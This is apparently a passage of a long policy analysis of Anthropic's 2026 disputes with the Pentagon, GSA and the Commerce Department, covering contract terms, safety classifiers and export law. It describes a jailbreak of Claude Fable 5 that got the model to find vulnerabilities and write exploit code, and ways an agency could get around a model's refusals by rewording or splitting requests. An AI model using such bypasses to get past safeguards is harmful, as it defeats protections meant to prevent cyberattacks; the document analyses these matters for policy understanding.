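Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given how grave a mistake could be. Language models sometimes depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and this risk is higher when a model acts with little or no supervision.

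Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans partly because Claude might collect more information about people than the user intended. More broadly, it argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that "existing law was not written to address."

Better models should weaken the first objection, and testing could show when it no longer holds. But the second gets stronger as models improve, because it becomes cheaper to analyse everyone's records.

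Hegseth's ultimatum alternatively threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President order companies to put national defence work first. The Pentagon would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The government instead declared Anthropic a danger to national security, and Judge Lin counted the contradiction against the government. Removing the restrictions from the contract would not have removed Claude's trained refusals. Anthropic's own staff would have had to train a version without them, and it is unclear whether the act could compel them to do so.

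### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI and Hegseth announced an agreement in principle within hours of the designation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI then published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", much the same permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI nevertheless says it has Anthropic's two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

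The contract says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This prohibits only what another rule already prohibits, and the Pentagon writes the department policy itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen it. But in the published text, the sentence on human control gives no date. Only the sentence on testing cites a dated document, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. This could matter because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

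The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only to the extent that existing authorities already did. The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of the vague wording, and Altman then announced stricter terms. The language added on March 2 prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The addition is a substantial restriction if the law would otherwise allow such tracking, but words like "deliberate" leave room to argue about surveillance that happens as a by-product of other work.

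OpenAI relies more on technical control than on these words. Its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers around them, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

In late April, Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to reporting by The Information, summarized in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the deal includes limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Google cannot veto a use, and it must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and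 the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can still turn down work. In February, it had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

Press accounts describe xAI's agreement as similar but do not give its wording. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted comparable terms and that only Anthropic refused.

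| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported | xAI's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Similar to OpenAI's and Google's |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate tracking, including with purchased data | Limits on mass surveillance, without a veto | Wording not public |
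| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or policy requires human control | Limits where human oversight is lacking, without a veto | Wording not public |
| Control of safeguards | None over copies already running | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them on request | Not public |

Anthropic wanted firm prohibitions that it had no technical means of enforcing, while OpenAI accepted looser ones but kept control of technical safeguards, including its classifiers. It is hard to say which approach protects people better, because OpenAI's depends on what its classifiers can recognize and whether the Pentagon lets it keep running them.

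The second condition soon looked doubtful. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump told national security agencies to protect the AI systems that troops depend on from outside control. The agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that runs its own blocking classifiers seems to have some of that capability. Claude Gov comes closer to meeting the requirement because Anthropic cannot reach the running copies.

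The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interpreted this provision as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is less explicit, and the same policies forbid unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) described the memorandum's treatment of civil liberties as mere "lip service".

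### The civilian version

Civilian agencies take their general rules on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending and management. GSA's draft relied on OMB memorandum M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems and on M-25-21 for the impact assessments that agencies must complete. In December 2025 OMB added guidance to carry out a presidential order against ideological bias in government AI. In that guidance, OMB imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and told agencies to revise their procurement policies.

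The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went much further. It gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting vendor terms. The system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies. But GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. So the draft would have cancelled usage restrictions and probably required vendors to switch off some classifiers, while leaving trained refusals in place.

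After strong objections from industry, GSA published a very different draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the new draft dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence and limited the government to the work described in each contract. The draft also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence, but PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so these developers may have no dealings with the contractor.

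GSA's final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, and it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rule. The clause applies when the government buys AI, and generally excludes tools that contractors use only internally. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately. They must also report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of a model at any time.

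Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. This precedence matters less if the clause grants no general right to every lawful use, because a vendor's restriction may then not conflict with the clause.

The government asked for nearly the same permission twice in one year and dropped it on the civilian side. On October 27, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, GSA expanded its own agreement with the company. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40% discount on usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase.

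### Who should decide

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument, because commanders answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, and a software company's executives do not. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. One vendor's refusal is hardly a veto while others are willing to sell, but OpenAI says several leading developers generally share its red lines. If they all enforced them, a few companies would decide what the military may do with the best available models. Amodei accepted in his February 26 statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

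Anthropic answered that it knew its product. In a January 15 email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. This argument is persuasive about autonomous weapons, because a developer sees how a model fails during months of training and testing before any customer uses it. The government should hear that evidence, test the model for itself, and then decide. A company's limit would be harder to defend if it stayed in place after the model had passed every reasonable test.

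Expertise counts for less with surveillance, where the main question is how much the government should know about its citizens. Anthropic has no special authority to answer that question. An any-lawful-use clause does not resolve it either, because a use can be lawful simply because Congress has not considered it. The executive branch writes many of the policies that fill such gaps, and where it does, the clause leaves the decision with the agency that wants to do the surveillance.

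Congress has mostly legislated on other aspects of military AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban based on who made a system, which bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from certain countries. For the next annual defence bill, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The update could give Congress a say over the weapons directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, a related dispute over what a seller may withhold. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power.

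### When the law is silent and the model refuses

Suppose a Pentagon office buys the phone location records of ten million Americans from data brokers. The office's contract permits all lawful uses of an AI model, and the office asks the model to work out where each person lives, worships and attends protests. No statute addresses this kind of analysis, and the office's lawyers conclude that it is lawful, but the model refuses to do it.

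The vendor may not have broken the contract. A contract that permits every lawful use stops the vendor from objecting to a use, but it does not guarantee that the model will do everything asked of it. Under GSA's March draft, using a classifier to block the request because of the vendor's policy would have been a breach, but the same refusal might not have been if it resulted from the model's training.

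The office has several ways around the refusal. It can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking steps, which may well work. It can ask the vendor to loosen the filters, and under Google's reported terms the vendor would have to do so. It can send the job to another company's model, or retrain an open-weight one on its own computers. If refusals are frequent enough to be a nuisance, it can end the contract and buy elsewhere.

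The vendor's choices depend on whether it finds out about the request. If its model runs as a static copy on a classified network, it will probably find out only when the office complains. It can then train a more compliant version, or decline and risk losing the business. A vendor with its own classifiers might detect the request as it happens. It could then object, under the language OpenAI added in March, that the contract forbids tracking Americans with purchased data. The office might reply that it was looking for foreign agents and that any tracking of Americans was incidental. If neither side gives way, the vendor can terminate the contract, but the office still has the records and any profiles it has already made.

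The ten million people can do very little. They did not sign the contract and normally could not enforce it. They are also unlikely to hear about the analysis. Someone who did hear of it could bring a constitutional claim, but would first have to show that the office had used their records.

Congress could forbid the analysis or require a warrant for it. Every vendor's contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude it, whether or not the vendor's model refused.

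### Where a contract stops

Even with flow-down clauses, a purchase contract binds only the government's suppliers. GSA's terms do not bind foreign governments, developers that never sell to Washington, or criminals who use a supplier's model to attack a hospital.

A vendor's restrictions also last only as long as its contract. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic, with different limits on surveillance and weapons, on the day it announced the designation. Under the June memorandum, national security agencies are to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors. This sensibly protects them from depending on one company, but it also lets an office try another model when one refuses a request.

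The government's terms have the same weakness, because a developer can refuse them. Anthropic kept its two restrictions by giving up the Pentagon's business, and continued releasing new models to everyone else.

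## Why did the Commerce Department restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Two of those new models led to Anthropic's second dispute with the government. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and they feared that hostile intelligence services would get hold of the models. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that weaker models could do everything the flaw had unlocked. Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic on that point, though nearly all of it comes from the company itself.

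### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better than this model at finding vulnerabilities (programming errors that let intruders into a computer system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of those errors). Security teams can use this ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, and criminals can use it to break into systems.

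To prevent misuse of Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who could use it. It offered the model, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organizations that defend important software. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model through the programme in April. Anyone could use Fable 5, so for that model the company relied heavily on safety classifiers. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

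Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. For example, a programmer debugging her own code may have a question blocked because it looks a little like one a hacker would ask. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage when somebody tricks a classifier, because a small trick may unlock only an answer that was blocked as a precaution, while the dangerous answers stay blocked.

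In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Testers from the company, the US and British governments and private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. A person close to the company said the government then approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

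### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read existing code and fix the errors. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to the Mythos models.

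Accounts differ on how Jassy came to raise the matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that he brought it up on a scheduled call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already asking about problems with the model.

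Some officials were already uneasy before Amazon's report. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive access to the earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. Someone close to Anthropic said the company had promptly ended one telecommunications company's access at the government's request. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

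On the morning of Friday, June 12, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials then demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and several tense calls with Dario Amodei followed. The two sides disagree about how much time Anthropic had. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and one spoke of "begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. The accounts may be partly compatible, since the 24 hours seem to run from Jassy's call on Thursday to the order on Friday, and officials spent some of that time talking to each other.

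Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

### What Lutnick ordered

The order was an is-informed letter that required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.

Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Lutnick did not explain how they might do so. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

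Commerce had published no standard for how capable a model must be, or how serious a jailbreak, before a licence is required. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and imposed the requirement "until further notice". He did not say what Anthropic would have to do to have the requirement removed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that officials said in later talks that they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns.

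Commerce also issued the order without the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require this review. So a few officials could restrict a very widely used product in a day, without having to persuade the other departments in writing.

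### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's complaint that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

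Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On June 30 it published more detailed results, reporting that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested at least eight models on reproducing the one exploit demonstration, and all succeeded, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company's first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had written exploit code, so its early description of the findings seems slightly too reassuring.

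If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could have got everything Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 elsewhere. A Chinese agency, for example, could have used Kimi. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms like Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

But officials also had to consider what someone else might get with the same method or a better one. Fable 5 has all the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, whereas a weaker model that reproduces Amazon's results has nothing more dangerous to unlock. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to those abilities were imminent. Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, unlocking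 routine defensive work, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. An outsider would need to try the method on harder tasks to judge between these positions, and the published results do not include such tests.

The broader worry about filters is reasonable, but it applies to any powerful model that depends on them. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Yet the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Commerce may have had evidence that Fable 5 was worse, but it has not published any.

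It is also unclear what Anthropic refused to do. Training and testing a new classifier takes more than an afternoon, so the only complete remedy before the deadline was probably to switch the model off. Anthropic considered that disproportionate and declined. Officials could fairly call this a refusal, though declining to switch off the model is not the same as ignoring the problem.

Some observers suspected that the feud with Anthropic had motivated the order. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The feud may well have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic. It probably does not explain the whole episode,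 since OpenAI also limited the release of its next model that month, although it did so at the administration's request, whereas Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution.

### The case for acting within hours

The government's best argument is that suspending a safe model would do much less harm than leaving a dangerous one online. Officials could restore a safe model later, and its users would have lost some time and money. An attacker might use a dangerous model to break into a bank or a power company, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the damage. Bessent was involved largely because officials feared that attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system.

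A slower procedure would also have created risks. A public rule can take months, and a public explanation of the flaw would have helped attackers find it. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which gave customers little time to build products around it. Every week of delay would have made a withdrawal more disruptive.

Officials also had good reason to take the warning seriously. It came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal. The assurance that the bypass was harmless came from Anthropic, which was selling the model, and officials could hardly have checked it in an afternoon. Anthropic had held back the earlier Mythos model because its hacking abilities made a wide release too risky, and the company did not expect Fable 5's safeguards to hold forever. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic also said that the government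 should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

All this makes a good case for taking Fable 5 offline on the evening of June 12, but a weaker one for what officials did over the next two weeks. Once the models were offline, officials could have given Anthropic a written account of the evidence and a list of conditions without adding to the danger. Instead, according to press accounts, they insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current technology.

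The urgency also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards has little bearing on a model that had fewer safeguards and that Anthropic gave to selected partners. The dispute over the partner list is a more likely reason. If so, Commerce was worried about both what the public could extract from Fable 5 and who had Mythos 5, and it addressed both concerns in one order.

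### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Co-founder Tom Brown helped lead the negotiations while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this arrangement helped reduce friction. Lutnick addressed his next two letters to Brown.

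| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Commerce reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person | The requirement lasts until further notice |
| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change | The right to alter the list at any time and to adjust the requirement |
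| June 30 | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn | The right to reimpose it if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

The June 26 list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could check a list of named organizations but not the general public. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees resolved Rozenshtein's mid-June concern that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

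Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted to a set of American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on giving more partners access to the model at home and abroad.

To address the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't cover other techniques. Anthropic said that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, programmers are putting up with these errors for a fairly small gain in security.

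CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Fable 5's return, but it also raises an awkward question for Commerce about Lutnick's order, because the older safeguards were already in place when he issued it.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government, some of which extended work it was already doing:

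- It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
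- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) found three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's June 30 letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The law firm noted that the specific terms remain undisclosed. It is therefore hard to say what would count as a breach. A breach could bring the controls back, and the letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happened.

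### What the government has not disclosed

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, when it had first told Anthropic of its concerns, and what criteria it would use to lift the order. They wanted answers by June 26. Commerce granted the partial exemption that day, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

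In July, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm, and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handles such assessments. Public accounts show that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but do not establish whether it had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out. If it had not, the government acted on another company's report and checked it later. That may be defensible in an emergency, but it differs from the independent assessment Kessler described.

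Amazon's full report would settle much of the technical dispute, but so far the public has only secondhand descriptions of it. Semafor reported that other companies, which it did not name, had also warned the government. Only anonymous sources have described what officials and Amodei said to each other on June 12, and most of those sources had an interest in defending one side.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the Trump administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Kessler was less troubled by the uncertainty and told the committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't join the voluntary review that President Trump set up ten days before the order.

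## Is answering a prompt over the internet an export?

The tools Kessler had in mind apply to exports. Lutnick's letter treated every use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by a foreign person as an export, although users received only answers and the weights stayed on the servers. Answering an ordinary prompt is probably not an export under the rules as BIS has written and explained them. Sending the weights abroad clearly is an export, and sending certain answers may be one.

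Anthropic needed a licence only if the models were items that the EAR cover, if giving someone access to them counted as exporting them, and if the provisions Lutnick cited let him require a licence for every foreign person. The government has a good argument on the first point and much weaker ones on the other two.

### Is a model an item the rules cover?

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover nearly all items in the United States and all items of American origin wherever they are. An item can be a physical product, software or technology. The regulations also cover items that are not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items. BIS puts these in a leftover class called EAR99. Companies can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but BIS can still require one.

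In the export rules, "technology" covers only information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this can be a product, a piece of software or another technology. Any other information is outside the rules altogether. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run a model without them.

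Lutnick's letter, though, named the models and not their weights. Mayer Brown called this the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and noted that the letter did not identify any other item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use. The distinction matters because a person can copy and send a weights file, but the Fable 5 that customers use also includes classifiers, servers and Anthropic's staff, which makes it look more like a service. BIS explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that it does not regulate services as such, except when Americans help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, or when someone services an item involved in a violation.

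Software and technology also fall outside the EAR once they are published, meaning made available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, so open-weight models are generally excluded. A subscription open to anyone who wants the information can also count as publication, and Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could rely on this exclusion.

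Commerce would have trouble arguing that Fable 5 falls outside the exception on the ground that subscribers paid for answers and never got the model. If using Fable 5 doesn't release the model to the user, there was no export and the exception is unnecessary. If it does, Anthropic had already released the model to any member of the public who opened an account. The exception could not cover Mythos 5 in either case, since only selected partners had it.

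### Does access release the model?

BIS defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on the technology or source code in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Even a brief look at a machine may not be a release if the viewer cannot work out from it how to build one. Three commenters asked BIS to state in the definition that the technology must actually be revealed. BIS declined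 because it thought the wording already made this clear.

A Fable 5 user types a question and reads an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is difficult to say what the exchange reveals about the model.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. An American company can therefore give a Brazilian engineer in Texas a controlled program in object code without making a deemed export, although emailing her the same file after she goes home would be an export. Letting her send questions to a program on someone else's server can hardly be a release if giving her the whole program is not.

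BIS had also answered questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In the earliest, BIS (2009) told a provider of computing power that its service was not subject to the EAR, because it was not sending the customer any product, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In January 2011, BIS considered a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might see customers' stored controlled data. BIS decided that the provider was not making deemed exports, because the provider was not the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a deemed exporter is by definition someone who has not exported anything in the usual sense, which is a fair criticism.

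The 2014 opinion is the most useful to an AI developer. A company had asked about an online store whose customers used full-featured applications on a server without downloading them. BIS replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that there was "no export of software", even when the users were foreign government agencies and the program was encryption software that would normally need a licence for them. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view literalist, since a foreigner using Photoshop on an American server gets the same features as he would from an installed copy. The criticism is reasonable as policy, but according to Mayer Brown, all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them widely.

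The opinions strongly support the view that using a model does not export the model, but they leave open whether a particular answer is an export. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two opinions covered only a narrow range of situations. In the 2009 case, the provider could not see which programs its customers ran, and the customers supplied their own data, whereas an AI developer supplies the model, which in turn supplies much of the content of each answer. BIS added in 2014 that, although no software left the country, "there may be export of technology in this context".

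Commerce could also cite a provision that BIS added in December 2024, under which a software key that lets a customer use a program needs the same licence as the program. An API key is also a code that lets a customer use a program, but the comparison is not very convincing, because BIS was writing about licence keys, which let customers use software or renew their right to it, and it left the 2014 opinion in place. Lutnick's letter relied on other provisions.

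### Did the cited provisions cover every foreign person?

Lutnick cited a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a regulation on military intelligence, section 744.22 of the EAR. Both let BIS impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, so he had some basis for acting by letter, but neither obviously supports what he ordered.

Section 4817 creates a procedure for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments must take part, allow a period for public comment, and consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work. The Secretary of Commerce then controls the technologies they have identified, if necessary through interim measures such as a letter to one company.

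Public accounts of the June order do not mention any such identification, and the two models were only three days old, which left no time for a comment period. The statute applies interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to" the procedure, although the government might argue that they exist for emergencies of this kind. "Interim" most naturally means before BIS has written a permanent rule, and does not suggest that the Secretary can skip the identification. The departments may have identified a broad class of AI models earlier, which would strengthen the government's argument, but the government would need to produce the finding.

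The Secretary also may not use section 4817, the statute Lutnick cited, to control anything protected by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b). That provision includes the Berman Amendment, which keeps the President from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials". Section 4817 therefore contains a limit that Harvard Law Review described the EAR as lacking, which is true of the regulations generally. The exception could matter, but no court has decided whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

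The military-intelligence rule is better suited to an emergency because it requires no prior procedure. Under *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain users or uses tied to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The users are the intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of those countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, wherever they are located. A separate rule covers civilian intelligence agencies.

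The government's best argument is the risk of diversion. A Russian military hacker might use an account in Toronto or Singapore rather than sign up under his own name from Moscow. The rule partly covers this, since BIS can require a licence for an export to a country that raises no concern itself if the item is likely to be sent on from there. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

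But if every foreign person is a possible front, the words "specific exports" and the list of countries no longer limit anything. The order covered Canadian accountants and Anthropic's British researchers on the same ground as Russian officers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this rule to require a licence regardless of country or use. Under the rule, BIS must also presume that it will deny a licence. That presumption makes sense for the GRU, but applied to everyone outside the United States, it would have made the licensing process Lutnick offered close to a ban.

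### Four cases

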